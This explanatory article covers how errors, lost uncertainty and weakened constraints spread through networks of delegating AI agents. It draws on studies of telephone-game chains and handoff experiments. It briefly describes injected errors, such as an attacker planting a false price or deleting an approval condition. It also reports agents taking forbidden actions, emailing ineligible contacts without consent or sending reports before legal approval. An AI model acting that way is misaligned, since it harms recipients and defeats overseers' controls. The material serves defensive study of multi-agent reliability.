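# How errors and distorted goals spread through networks of AI agents

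## Agents that delegate and what passes between them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as web search or email and keeping some memory of what it has done. Developers increasingly use these agents in teams, where one agent divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and builds on what they return. A team can do more than a single agent, but much of the information each agent uses comes from other agents, and often nobody has checked it. A wrong figure or a dropped condition can pass from one agent to the next and end up in a contract, a payment or an email to the wrong people.

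In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. ("Plans" means only that the model outputs something we would call a plan if a person had written it.) The model itself produces only text, so ordinary software has to do the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's prompt, processes its answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Reid and colleagues divide that code into a harness, which runs the loop, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory, though people often use "scaffold" for both.

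If the model outputs a request to look up a price, the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again. It can also stop and ask a person before a risky action goes ahead. The text the scaffold gives the model is called its context, and the model has only this and what it learned in training to work from. If a condition never enters the context, the agent can comply with it only by luck.

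Delegation increases the number of contexts. A principal is the person or agent for whom a delegated task is done. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, and combines the results. A handoff is the message or document through which one agent passes work to the next. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an orchestrator that plans the research and creates several sub-agents to search at the same time. Its early handoffs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear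 limits to its task.

Sub-agents depend heavily on the handoff because it is usually all the information they have about the job. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh conversation, and according to Anthropic's documentation only its final message goes back to the parent agent that created it. The searches and failed attempts behind that message stay in the sub-agent's conversation. The parent agent may then summarise the message again before passing it on.

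Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three good reasons to use multiple agents: to keep irrelevant material out of an agent's context, to run independent parts in parallel, and to give each agent a small set of tools suited to its job. According to the guide, the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefits in other cases. Companies seem to have been cautious too. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming, where commercial tools already created teams of worker agents.

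### A report on three suppliers

A small invented case will make the rest easier to follow. A purchasing manager needs 200 pumps and gives an orchestrator this request:

> Compare Alder, Birch and Cedar as suppliers of 200 pumps. Recommend the cheapest one that holds a valid safety certificate. Email the report to the board, but only after the legal department has approved it.

The last clause is a binding constraint, a condition that forbids an action until someone has met it. The orchestrator has three sub-agents: a researcher, a writer and a sender. It begins with the researcher.

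> For Alder, Birch and Cedar, find the current price per pump, the delivery time and the status of the safety certificate. Use the suppliers' own price lists and the public certificate register. Return one line per supplier and name your sources. Do not recommend a supplier.

The researcher returns its findings:

> Alder charges $48 per pump and delivers in 30 days, but its certificate expired in June and renewal is pending. Birch charges $63 and delivers in 10 days. Cedar charges $55 and delivers in 14 days. Birch and Cedar both have valid certificates. The prices come from the suppliers' price lists, and the certificate status comes from the public register.

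The orchestrator copies these lines in full into its handoff to the writer, under the following assignment:

> Write a two-page report for the board comparing the three suppliers. Recommend the cheapest one with a valid safety certificate. Use only the findings below.

The writer returns the report with a short covering note:

> The report recommends Cedar at $55 per pump. Alder costs less, at $48, but its certificate expired in June and the renewal is pending. Birch has a valid certificate but costs $63.

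Now the sender receives the report and its instructions:

> Send this report to the legal department and ask for approval. Email it to the board only after legal has approved this version in writing. If legal refuses or asks for changes, do not email the board; report back to me.

When the approval has come in, the sender does its part and closes the job:

> Legal approved this version in writing. I then emailed it to the board.

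A hop is one passage of content from one agent to another. Even here, where everything has gone well, Cedar's price makes four hops, from the researcher to the orchestrator, then to the writer, back to the orchestrator, and finally to the sender. The legal condition makes only one. The researcher and the writer never receive it, so a single sentence in the handoff to the sender is all that stops the email from being sent.

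All these handoffs are free text. Reid and colleagues recommend forms with fixed fields instead, and illustrate the difference with a travel booking. A company chatbot passes on an employee's request for a trip to Sydney without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty airport field would have made the agent stop and ask. Nothing in the chatbot's message was false, so "corrupted information" has to cover factual claims that have lost necessary content on their way through the network, as well as those that have become false.

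### The network as a graph

Researchers usually draw a team of agents as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and an arrow from A to B means that A's output enters B's input. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) both define the arrow this way. A direct message counts as an arrow, and so does a file that A writes and B opens. The supplier team has six arrows, one from the orchestrator to each sub-agent and one back from each. There is no arrow from the researcher to the writer, so a price reaches the writer only through the orchestrator.

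A network's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. If five agents, A to E, form a chain, A passes its output to B, B to C, and so on to E. In a star, A exchanges messages with the other four, which don't communicate directly with one another. A tree has levels, so A might direct B and C while B directs D and E. In a mesh, agents exchange output directly with several others, and messages don't all pass through a single agent. In the densest mesh, every agent receives output from every other.

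| Topology | Arrows | Number of arrows | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A→B→C→D→E | 4 | 4 hops |
| Star | both ways between A and each of B, C, D, E | 8 | 2 hops |
| Tree | both ways between A and B, A and C, B and D, B and E | 8 | 3 hops |
| Densest mesh | both ways between all ten pairs | 20 | 1 hop |

An agent whose output reaches many others, such as A in the star, is a hub. The orchestrator of the supplier report is one.

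Commercial products already use most of these shapes. OpenAI's programming interface lets a root agent create sub-agents, which can create their own. It sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents, but by default only three sub-agents work at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers both sub-agents that return results to their caller, which form a star, and "agent teams" whose members message each other directly, which form a mesh.

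Papers use the names of these topologies differently. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, uses two-way links in its chain, so content can also travel back up the line. Chataigner and colleagues treat "mesh" and "fully connected" as two separate topologies. Anyone who compares results on "chains" or "meshes" first has to check which agents can send content to which in each study.

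A graph also leaves out the order of events. Chataigner and colleagues therefore add a schedule of which agents respond in each round and a rule for the final decision, such as a majority vote or one chosen agent's last answer. In their example of a hiring process, a résumé screener sends its output to a personnel assistant and a hiring manager, which also send output to each other. The screener responds once, the assistant and the manager then alternate for two turns each, and the manager's last answer is the final decision. In a loop like this, a mistake by the assistant can come back to it a round later in the manager's answer, where it may look like independent confirmation.

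### Information, instructions and permission

An arrow can carry three things: information, instructions and permission. "Cedar: $55" is information, a claim about the world that may be true or false. "Use only the findings below" is an instruction, which can fail to match what the principal wanted but cannot be false. Permission is the authority to act, such as the sender's authority to email the board once legal has agreed.

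In its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic distinguishes information from instructions. An orchestrator counts as a principal of its sub-agents, so they should give weight to its instructions, but what they return to it counts only as information. If the researcher's findings had included the line "email this to the board today", the orchestrator should have noted the line but would not have been obliged to obey it. Nothing in the medium enforces this norm, because findings and commands both reach the model as text in the same context, and a model can confuse them. Claude Code now scans a sub-agent's final message for passages that look like instructions before the parent agent receives it.

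A message can ask for an action without giving anyone the authority to take it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. In practice, the software often determines what each agent can do, whatever the handoff contains. In OpenAI's system, all agents in the tree have access to the same tools. In a supplier team built on it, the writer would be able to email the board even though its assignment never mentions email. The agent assigned to send the message would also have the email tool from the start, but it wouldn't have permission to use it for this purpose until legal approved. The paper counts sending an external email among the irreversible acts that need stricter control than, for example, drafting one. A faulty draft wastes an hour of someone's time, but a message to the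 board is as hard to take back as an external email.

### Four kinds of trouble

Suppose the researcher misreads Birch's price list and reports $36 where the list has $63. The list was correct, so the error began with the researcher.

The writer then receives the mistaken finding "Birch: $36, certificate valid" and recommends Birch. Xie and colleagues distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or lack support in the evidence and instructions an agent was given. The researcher made both kinds of error. The writer's report is false but faithful to its input, so the wrong price can be caught only by checking the price list, not by comparing the report with the findings.

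Whether an error has passed to the next agent depends on what that agent does with it. Xie and colleagues say an agent has adopted a false claim when its output asserts the claim or its conclusion would not hold without it. Recommending Birch meets that test even if the report never states the price. A writer that noted "the findings give $36 for Birch, which looks like a misprint" would have mentioned the error without adopting it. Lost content can do as much damage as a false figure. If the words "certificate expired in June" never reach the writer, the report recommends Alder at $48.

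Goal distortion is a difference between what the principal wanted and what a later agent is told to do or pursues. For example, the principal may want legal to approve a report before it goes to the board, but the agent that sends it is told only "Email this report to the board." Even if every price in the report is correct and the agent follows its instructions exactly, the board receives a document that legal has not approved. Fact-checking the report would not have prevented this.

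An injected error is one that somebody places in the network on purpose. A competitor of Cedar's might plant a false price on a page that the researcher will visit. An experimenter can inject an error with more control. Chataigner and colleagues replace a chosen agent's output in a chosen round with text written in advance, then compare the run with one in which they didn't intervene. The writer receives the same characters whether the "$36" was planted or misread, but an attacker can choose where to place the error and how to word it, and may choose a hub. The kinds also overlap, because "injected" describes where an error came from and "distorted goal" describes what it altered. For example, an attacker who deletes the sentence about legal approval has injected a distorted goal.

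### Why networks of AI agents may differ from human ones

People have always garbled messages and misunderstood orders. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) begin with this problem in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, citing the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence usually comes out changed at the end of the line. They raise three concerns about AI agents. First, information can become corrupted as it moves through a network, which they illustrate with a small experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote news articles. Second, goals can become distorted as they pass down a chain of delegation, giving the agent that delegated a worse result. Third, certain network structures may allow, or even encourage, the spread of errors that malicious agents introduce deliberately, so the same error might die out in one network structure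 and take over another.

Human networks are likely to change in three ways as AI agents replace people in them. They may become much larger, because software is quick and easy to copy. Interactions may become much faster, because AI systems transmit information and act faster than people. Connections may become much denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised program can.

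These were forecasts in February 2025. The first seems right about what the technology permits, since a developer can now let one request grow into a tree of agents with no set limit, but the firms Reid and colleagues consulted were making little use of that freedom. Speed matters mainly because it leaves less time for correction. If the researcher, the writer and the sender finish within minutes, the purchasing manager has no natural point at which to notice that Birch's price has become suspiciously low. Density is harder to judge. More connections give an error more routes, but they also give an agent more sources to compare. A writer that received reports from two researchers might notice that one gave a price of $36 and the other $63.

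## How information changes along a chain of agents

If the researcher reads every price list correctly and the board still receives a wrong price, the error must have arisen as the claim passed from one agent to another. The misread price of $36 differs because it was wrong before any agent passed it on.

Take the finding "Alder charges $48, but its certificate expired in June and renewal is pending." Four things can happen to it:

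- **Random loss.** A detail drops out, and not the same one each time the chain runs. One report lacks the price, another the month.
- **Drift in a constant direction.** Every agent makes a similar small change, so the changes add up. "Expired" becomes "lapsed", then "awaiting renewal", then "in renewal".
- **Invention.** An agent adds something nobody supplied, such as a renewal date in August.
- **Loss of stated uncertainty.** The researcher writes that renewal "will probably go through", and the writer reports that it will.

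Running the chain twice and comparing the results would expose a random loss, but both runs would probably drift the same way.

### Loss and repair at each hop

In the simplest model, each hop keeps a fact with probability r, whatever happened at earlier hops, so the fact survives k hops with probability r^k. With r = 0.95, Cedar's price has an 81% chance of surviving its four hops. The chance of loss is 22.6% after five hops and passes 50% at the fourteenth. A recommendation usually depends on several facts. If it depends on three prices, and each makes four hops independently, all three arrive intact only 54% of the time (0.95^12).

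Agents can also put things right. Let a be the chance that a hop corrupts a correct fact and b the chance that it restores a corrupted one. If a share x of the facts is wrong before a hop, the share wrong afterwards is

x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a = a + (1 − a − b)x.

The first term counts wrong facts that the agent failed to repair, and the second counts correct facts that it has just spoiled. The share stops changing when repairs and new errors balance, which happens at a/(a+b). Each hop multiplies the remaining distance from that level by (1 − a − b). A chain that starts with every fact correct therefore has, after k hops, a share wrong of

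a/(a+b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^k).

With a = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Hops | Share wrong, with repair (b = 0.10) | Share wrong, without repair (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 32.0% | 64.2% |
| Long run | 33.3% | 100% |

Repair makes little difference in a short chain, because there are few errors to repair, but over a long chain it determines whether any correct facts survive. The long-run share of wrong facts doesn't depend on the starting point. With the same a and b, a chain that began with 60% of its facts wrong would improve towards 33%.

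A constant b is probably too optimistic, since an error can become harder to recognise as agents build on it. If no one catches the $36 price for Birch, the next agent multiplies it by 200 pumps and gets $7,200. Another reports that Birch saves $3,800 compared with Cedar, and the last one writes that Birch is the clear choice on cost. By then the report no longer contains a unit price to check against the price list. Singh and Pawar studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball* by injecting 346 errors into a financial analysis pipeline of four agents. gpt-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. They estimate that an error's chance of escaping detection rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between agents to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

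### What a later agent has to go on

An agent can restore a fact only if it has something to restore it from. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X be the suppliers' price lists, Y the researcher's findings and Z the writer's report. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

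I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

However good the writer is, the report can't contain more information about the price lists than the findings did.

Suppose a certificate is equally likely to be valid or expired, and each hop reverses the stated status 5% of the time. The register entry contains one bit of information about the status. The message contains 0.71 bits after one hop and 0.27 bits after five. A second reversal sometimes restores the correct status, but no agent can tell when that has happened.

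The theorem also implies that repair favours the truth only if the agent has evidence beyond the previous text. Suppose an agent sees only that text and changes "expired" to "valid" 10% of the time and "valid" to "expired" 5% of the time. For a supplier with a valid certificate, these are the repair and corruption rates in the table. For a supplier whose certificate has expired, the two rates are swapped, and the share of wrong answers approaches 67%. In the long run, such a chain returns the same mix of answers whatever the register contains.

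Agents often have other evidence. If the writer can open the price lists, the report no longer depends on them only through the findings. The inequality then places no such limit on the report, and the writer can restore a figure that was lost from the findings. The model's training also helps with common knowledge, but not with this week's price for a pump. In the supplier team, the writer is instructed to use only the findings, so it can't use the price lists. This prevents some inventions, but it also prevents the writer from correcting the researcher.

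Agents can also avoid the limits of a one-way chain by letting the receiver ask for what it needs. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a manual of 16 or 64 service decisions and another an error code to look up. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that models process. When the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, a fixed rule for choosing them led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the second agent sent its code first, all 100 answers were correct with both Qwen models in the main test. A more compact encoding removed this advantage because the whole manual then fitted into the message.

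An agent may still fail to use information it receives. In a follow-up, Chu and Shen sent a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and the receiving model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

### Telephone games

In the experiments closest to the one-way chain, each agent receives only the last text and passes on its own version. Hammond and colleagues had models rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles repeatedly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same experiment in more detail. Each rewrite followed a different style instruction, then GPT-3.5 answered the same ten questions about the article and GPT-4 graded the answers. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was constant, each rewrite kept about 94%, close to the 95% in the examples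 above. The results don't show whether a rewrite dropped a fact or falsified it, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and tracked individual facts. They wrote a 195-word article about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then ran 100 chains of 100 agents, in which each agent had to share the important parts of the text it received with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words.

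Most of the loss happened early. Only about nine details remained after 20 hops, and little changed afterwards. If the rate of loss had been constant, keeping a third of the details over 100 hops would have meant keeping about 98.9% at each hop, and 21 details would have remained after 20. Some details survived much better than others. The name of the city survived in every chain and the result of the council vote in 30% of them, while percentages, quotations and hedges typically disappeared within three hops. Similarly, in a supplier report, the name "Cedar" would probably outlast the evidence that Cedar's certificate is valid. Some of the loss comes from following instructions, since an agent that has to share the important parts must leave something out. But asking the model to present the text to a human reader did not bring back the lost details, as the data-processing inequality implies.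 People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the original, but remembered fewer of the facts.

Invented details can build up when models translate a text repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate documents from English into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, it was about a bus that had been fined $50,000 over a large rock. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision and an explosion. The number 50,000 remained throughout while the event it was attached to changed, so a check for that number alone would have passed every version.

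The main test used 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Another model scored each translated version by splitting it into single claims and checking them against the original. On the news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. When the route went through both languages and the two models took turns at random, the original supported only about 6% of the claims after ten rounds. A route through four languages did slightly worse, at 5%, but each of its rounds contained five translations instead of three, so the extra translations may explain the difference, rather than the variety of languages.

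Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had a considerable effect. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's accuracy on the French route dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the chain had reached a text that further rounds of translation left unchanged.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied resting points of this kind, which they call attractors. An attractor is a value that chains approach from many different starting points. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models, using 20 starting texts and repeating each chain five times. Depending on the task, the agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each property of the text, such as its length, the team fitted a straight line:

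final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the result back into the equation makes it converge to I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, with I = 400 characters and s = 0.2, texts of any starting length would approach 500 characters. The repair formula is the same equation for a single hop, with its attractor at a/(a + b) and a strength of a + b.

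Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell almost to zero within a few steps. The direction of other changes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Looser tasks pulled texts more strongly toward attractors, the levels at which properties such as length settle over repeated steps. The pull was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". The method finds an attractor whenever the fitted line has a slope below one, so the existence of attractors is less surprising than it sounds. Their positions are more useful, since a test of one step can miss them. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's text was far less toxic.

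How much of a message survives also depends on the agents' instructions. Liu and colleagues (2025) passed a rumour through 15 agents and reported high fidelity. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, criticises the experiment because its prompt told the agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors repeated the experiment without that phrase, the messages moved away from the original significantly faster. The decline did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two are equal.

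The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use agents as stand-ins for gossiping people, but it is encouraging for agents working as a team, because a developer can ask them to be accurate. Mohamed and colleagues found the same effect in translation, where a prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail preserved more of the facts. A retention rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a rate measured under "share the important parts" shouldn't be applied to an agent told to copy a price exactly.

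### Chains in which agents see more

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that hallucination can decrease along a chain of agents. A hallucination is a fluent statement that the evidence doesn't support. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier outputs, and wrote an updated answer. They split the answers into single claims, compared these with reference facts and had a language model judge them. In the chains of three, the resulting hallucination score (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

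Both can fall together because an agent can get rid of a doubtful claim by deleting it or making it vague. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked claims from one agent to the next and classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as hallucinations that persisted, and 7.3% as hallucinations that grew worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were correct claims that the next agent spoiled or needlessly removed.

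The headline improvement of 0.15 overstates what the chain itself achieved. The average scores for LLaMA-3-70B and for the third agent are identical to six decimal places, so LLaMA evidently always came third in the main test. The averages for GPT-5.3 match the first position in the same way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving to a better model. In a separate test of different orders, where lower scores are also better, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last, after the other two. Seeing their answers seems to have helped it by roughly 0.08 to 0.09, well short of 0.15.

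These chains improved while the telephone games got worse, probably mainly because each agent could see the earlier answers. If the third agent in a telephone game drops a detail, the fourth agent never sees it. In the cascade, the fourth agent would still have the first agent's answer in its context and could restore the detail. The models also knew something about photosynthesis and DNA from training, which gave them an independent basis for correcting one another.

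The starting points differed too. A telephone game begins with an intact text, so any change in the facts is a loss, whereas the cascade began with answers that needed many corrections. In the repair formula, a chain can rise or fall to the long-run level, depending on whether it starts below or above it. Jamshidi and colleagues use an equation of the same form for their scores but leave estimating its coefficients to future work, so the level at which their chains would settle is unknown. The obvious next test would be to vary what the agents can see while keeping the task and the models the same, which none of these chain experiments did.

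Seeing earlier answers also does not replace consulting a source. A single model that first retrieved documents scored 0.798 for factual accuracy in one of the team's comparisons and 0.815 in another, above the cascade's 0.769 in both, although the single model hallucinated more.

### The loss of stated uncertainty

Doubt is easily lost in a handoff because the next agent can carry on without it. Suppose the certificate register is offline and the researcher finds Cedar's certificate only on an old copy of the page. If the handoff has a field for the status, the researcher may fill in "valid", just as it would after checking the live register. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as many different states of knowledge ending up as the same message. An agent can write identical text whether it chose confidently or found two options nearly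 tied. The next agent may then trust the finding more than the evidence warrants, partly because a neatly completed field looks as if somebody has checked it.

The later agent might notice by itself that the evidence is thin, but it would have to reassess the risk without knowing which alternatives the researcher had considered. When Shi and colleagues added a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty, the later agent became less overconfident with every model they tested. They would prefer to attach part of the first model's internal numerical state to the handoff, because a single confidence score doesn't show why a finding is doubtful. However, people can't easily read such a signal.

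*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the confidence of the last agent in a chain is a poor guide to the confidence of the agent that supplied the answer. In its experiment, an orchestrator relayed a sub-agent's reply, and the experimenters applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents. They used three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on tasks that included recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. An orchestrator can thus look confident about an answer that its sub-agent had largely guessed.

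Stating doubt explicitly helps only as long as agents keep the hedge when they pass the text on. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, hedged phrases had a half-life of one hop, so a budget described as "likely to increase" could soon become one that would increase. In another of their experiments, chains made cautious texts more assertive and confident texts less so. The researchers wrote ten texts on artificial sweeteners that stated the same facts with very different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and sent each through 100 chains. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

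After 100 hops, a reader could infer almost nothing from the tone about how sure the first author had been. Readers need to distinguish guesses from well-established facts, and a moderate tone makes this harder, even if it sounds responsible, because it makes guesses look better supported than they are and facts seem doubtful.

Models don't always report numbers well when they use them instead of words. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents worked together to solve mazes by exchanging either their chosen actions or their probabilities. A single stated probability did not seem to reflect a model's uncertainty accurately enough to improve the collaboration. Correcting the probabilities for systematic bias made them useful, in GPT-5's case after several rounds of communication.

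An accurate probability can leave out information that another agent needs. Chu and Shen give the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can correctly put the chance of a match at 50%. Sharing these estimates doesn't tell them whether the connectors match, but sharing the types does. In a test that also involved capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying specifications gave 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the 16 failures came from what was sent.

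## How delegated goals become distorted

Suppose the purchasing manager wants a report emailed to the board only after legal approves it, but the sender receives this message: "Email the report to the board. Legal has not approved it yet." The recipient and the approval status are correct, but the message leaves out the instruction to wait for approval, so the sender has been told to send the report anyway.

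A delegated goal has at least five parts. A handoff can change any of them without containing a single false statement about the suppliers.

| Part of the goal | In the supplier request | A handoff that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Compare three suppliers and recommend one | "Make the case for Cedar." |
| Constraints | A valid certificate; legal approval before the email | "Legal should see this at some point." |
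| Priorities | Certificate first, then price | "Weigh up price and certification." |
| Stopping conditions | Report back if legal refuses | "Get this to the board today." |
| Authority | Email this version to the board once legal approves | "Handle communication with the board." |

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a handoff can preserve: the information that a condition exists, and the condition's role in deciding what the next agent may do. The two lines to the sender preserved only the information.

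### Requirements that go missing

An agent that isn't told a message needs legal review has no reason to wait for that review before sending it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested what an agent does when its instructions leave out such conditions. The agent worked for a fictional Hong Kong wealth manager and had to email a quarterly update, choosing the recipients from 415 invented contacts. Only 14 of them were existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. One version of the instructions stated those three conditions in a single sentence, while the other mentioned only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, without withdrawing any of the conditions.

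With the vague instructions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and reached as many as 220 contacts. With the full instructions, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15. (The abstract compares the 13 with 2, but the 2 appears to come from a milder test with three messages.) The experiment involved no handoff, but a sub-agent that doesn't receive the conditions in a handoff is in the same position as the agent with vague instructions.

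The agent also had to choose which condition to give up, since nobody had ranked them. In one dataset with 14 eligible contacts, dropping the investor requirement would have raised the pool to 94, and dropping consent would have raised it to 140. The agent dropped the investor requirement. In another dataset, dropping the investor requirement would have raised the pool only from 8 to 19, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that regulatory weight played no part in the choice. The first dataset suggests that it played some part, because the agent kept consent even though dropping it would have added more contacts. Still, marketing without consent is a criminal offence in Hong Kong, and the agent gave up that condition when keeping it would have limited the pool to 19.

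Sometimes the orchestrator has the requirement and fails to pass it on. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for simulated business customers. In the team's own harness, an orchestrator interviews the customer and delegates the programming to a sub-agent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it. The finished program receives attached documents in a field named "file_data". In one build, the orchestrator told the sub-agent that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three other field names, so the program never read the contracts it was meant to check.

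In an audit of 292 builds by seven models, the orchestrator had the field name but left it out of every handoff in 29 builds (9.9%). All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to read attachments. On the contract-checking task, builds with this omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The omission never occurred with Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, but it occurred in 4 of GPT-5.5's 18 attachment builds and in 8 of GPT-OSS-120B's. More context was probably lost than this count shows, because an audit can search code for a field name but not for a customer's preference that was left out of a handoff.

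### When a requirement becomes advice

The legal condition can also reach the sender in a weaker form. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent may share a vendor summary outside the company only after a security review. A reviewer notices that the approval is missing. In the handoff, the approval then becomes a formality that should not block the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway.

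One study examined this kind of loss in 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the whole record first identified a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action. A generator then wrote a handoff, and an executor that saw the handoff but not the full policy chose from a fixed list of actions. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode and the permissions never changed, so any later failure came from the handoff or from the executor's response to it.

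The team recorded each blocker in four fields. For the supplier report they would be:

- stop status: do not email the board yet
- prerequisite: written approval of this version
- responsible authority: the legal department
- fallback: ask legal for approval, and report back if it refuses

A handoff "deactivated" the blocker if the action no longer had to wait for the condition. This could happen when the handoff presented the condition as a caveat or dropped a field that the next agent needed. The experiment compared direct copies of the blocker with five kinds of altered handoff. For each kind, the table gives an invented supplier example and the results for the variant that deactivated the most blockers in the main experiment.

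| Kind of handoff | Supplier version | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | "Do not email the board until legal approves in writing." | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | "Cedar recommended, legal review pending." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Deferred ownership | "Check whether this still needs approval." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated agreement that the risk is low | "We all see this report as routine." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
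| Plan placed before the blocker | "The board meets at four. Send the report and mention the legal review." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent | "Legal approved last quarter's report." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Deferred ownership led to about twice as many forbidden actions as repeated compression, although compression damaged more handoffs. This is probably because deferral leaves the executor to judge a matter that was a named department's duty, while a bare summary only omits information. A gentler form of compression that kept the record's structure deactivated 27.8% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions, so damaged handoffs do not always result in forbidden actions.

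To find out which fields mattered, the team restored them one at a time, using 64 newly written handoffs for each repair. Without repairs, 81.2% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Restoring the prerequisite alone lowered the rate only to 73.4%. Restoring the authority alone lowered it to 21.9%, the fallback alone to 10.9%, and the stop status alone to 0%. An explicit order not to act evidently helped executors more than a reminder that approval was missing.

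In a stricter comparison, the team ran each of the same 64 damaged handoffs through two executor set-ups. Restoring the full record cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0% and raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%. The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action. Forbidden actions stayed at 0% when the team left out the fallback and kept the old recommendation, so the replacement was not needed to prevent them.

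Telling the executor to check for authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs, 95.3% of which still had a deactivated blocker. The check protects only the decision it was added to. If the sender stops because of the check but then passes the same handoff to an agent without it, the board may still get the report.

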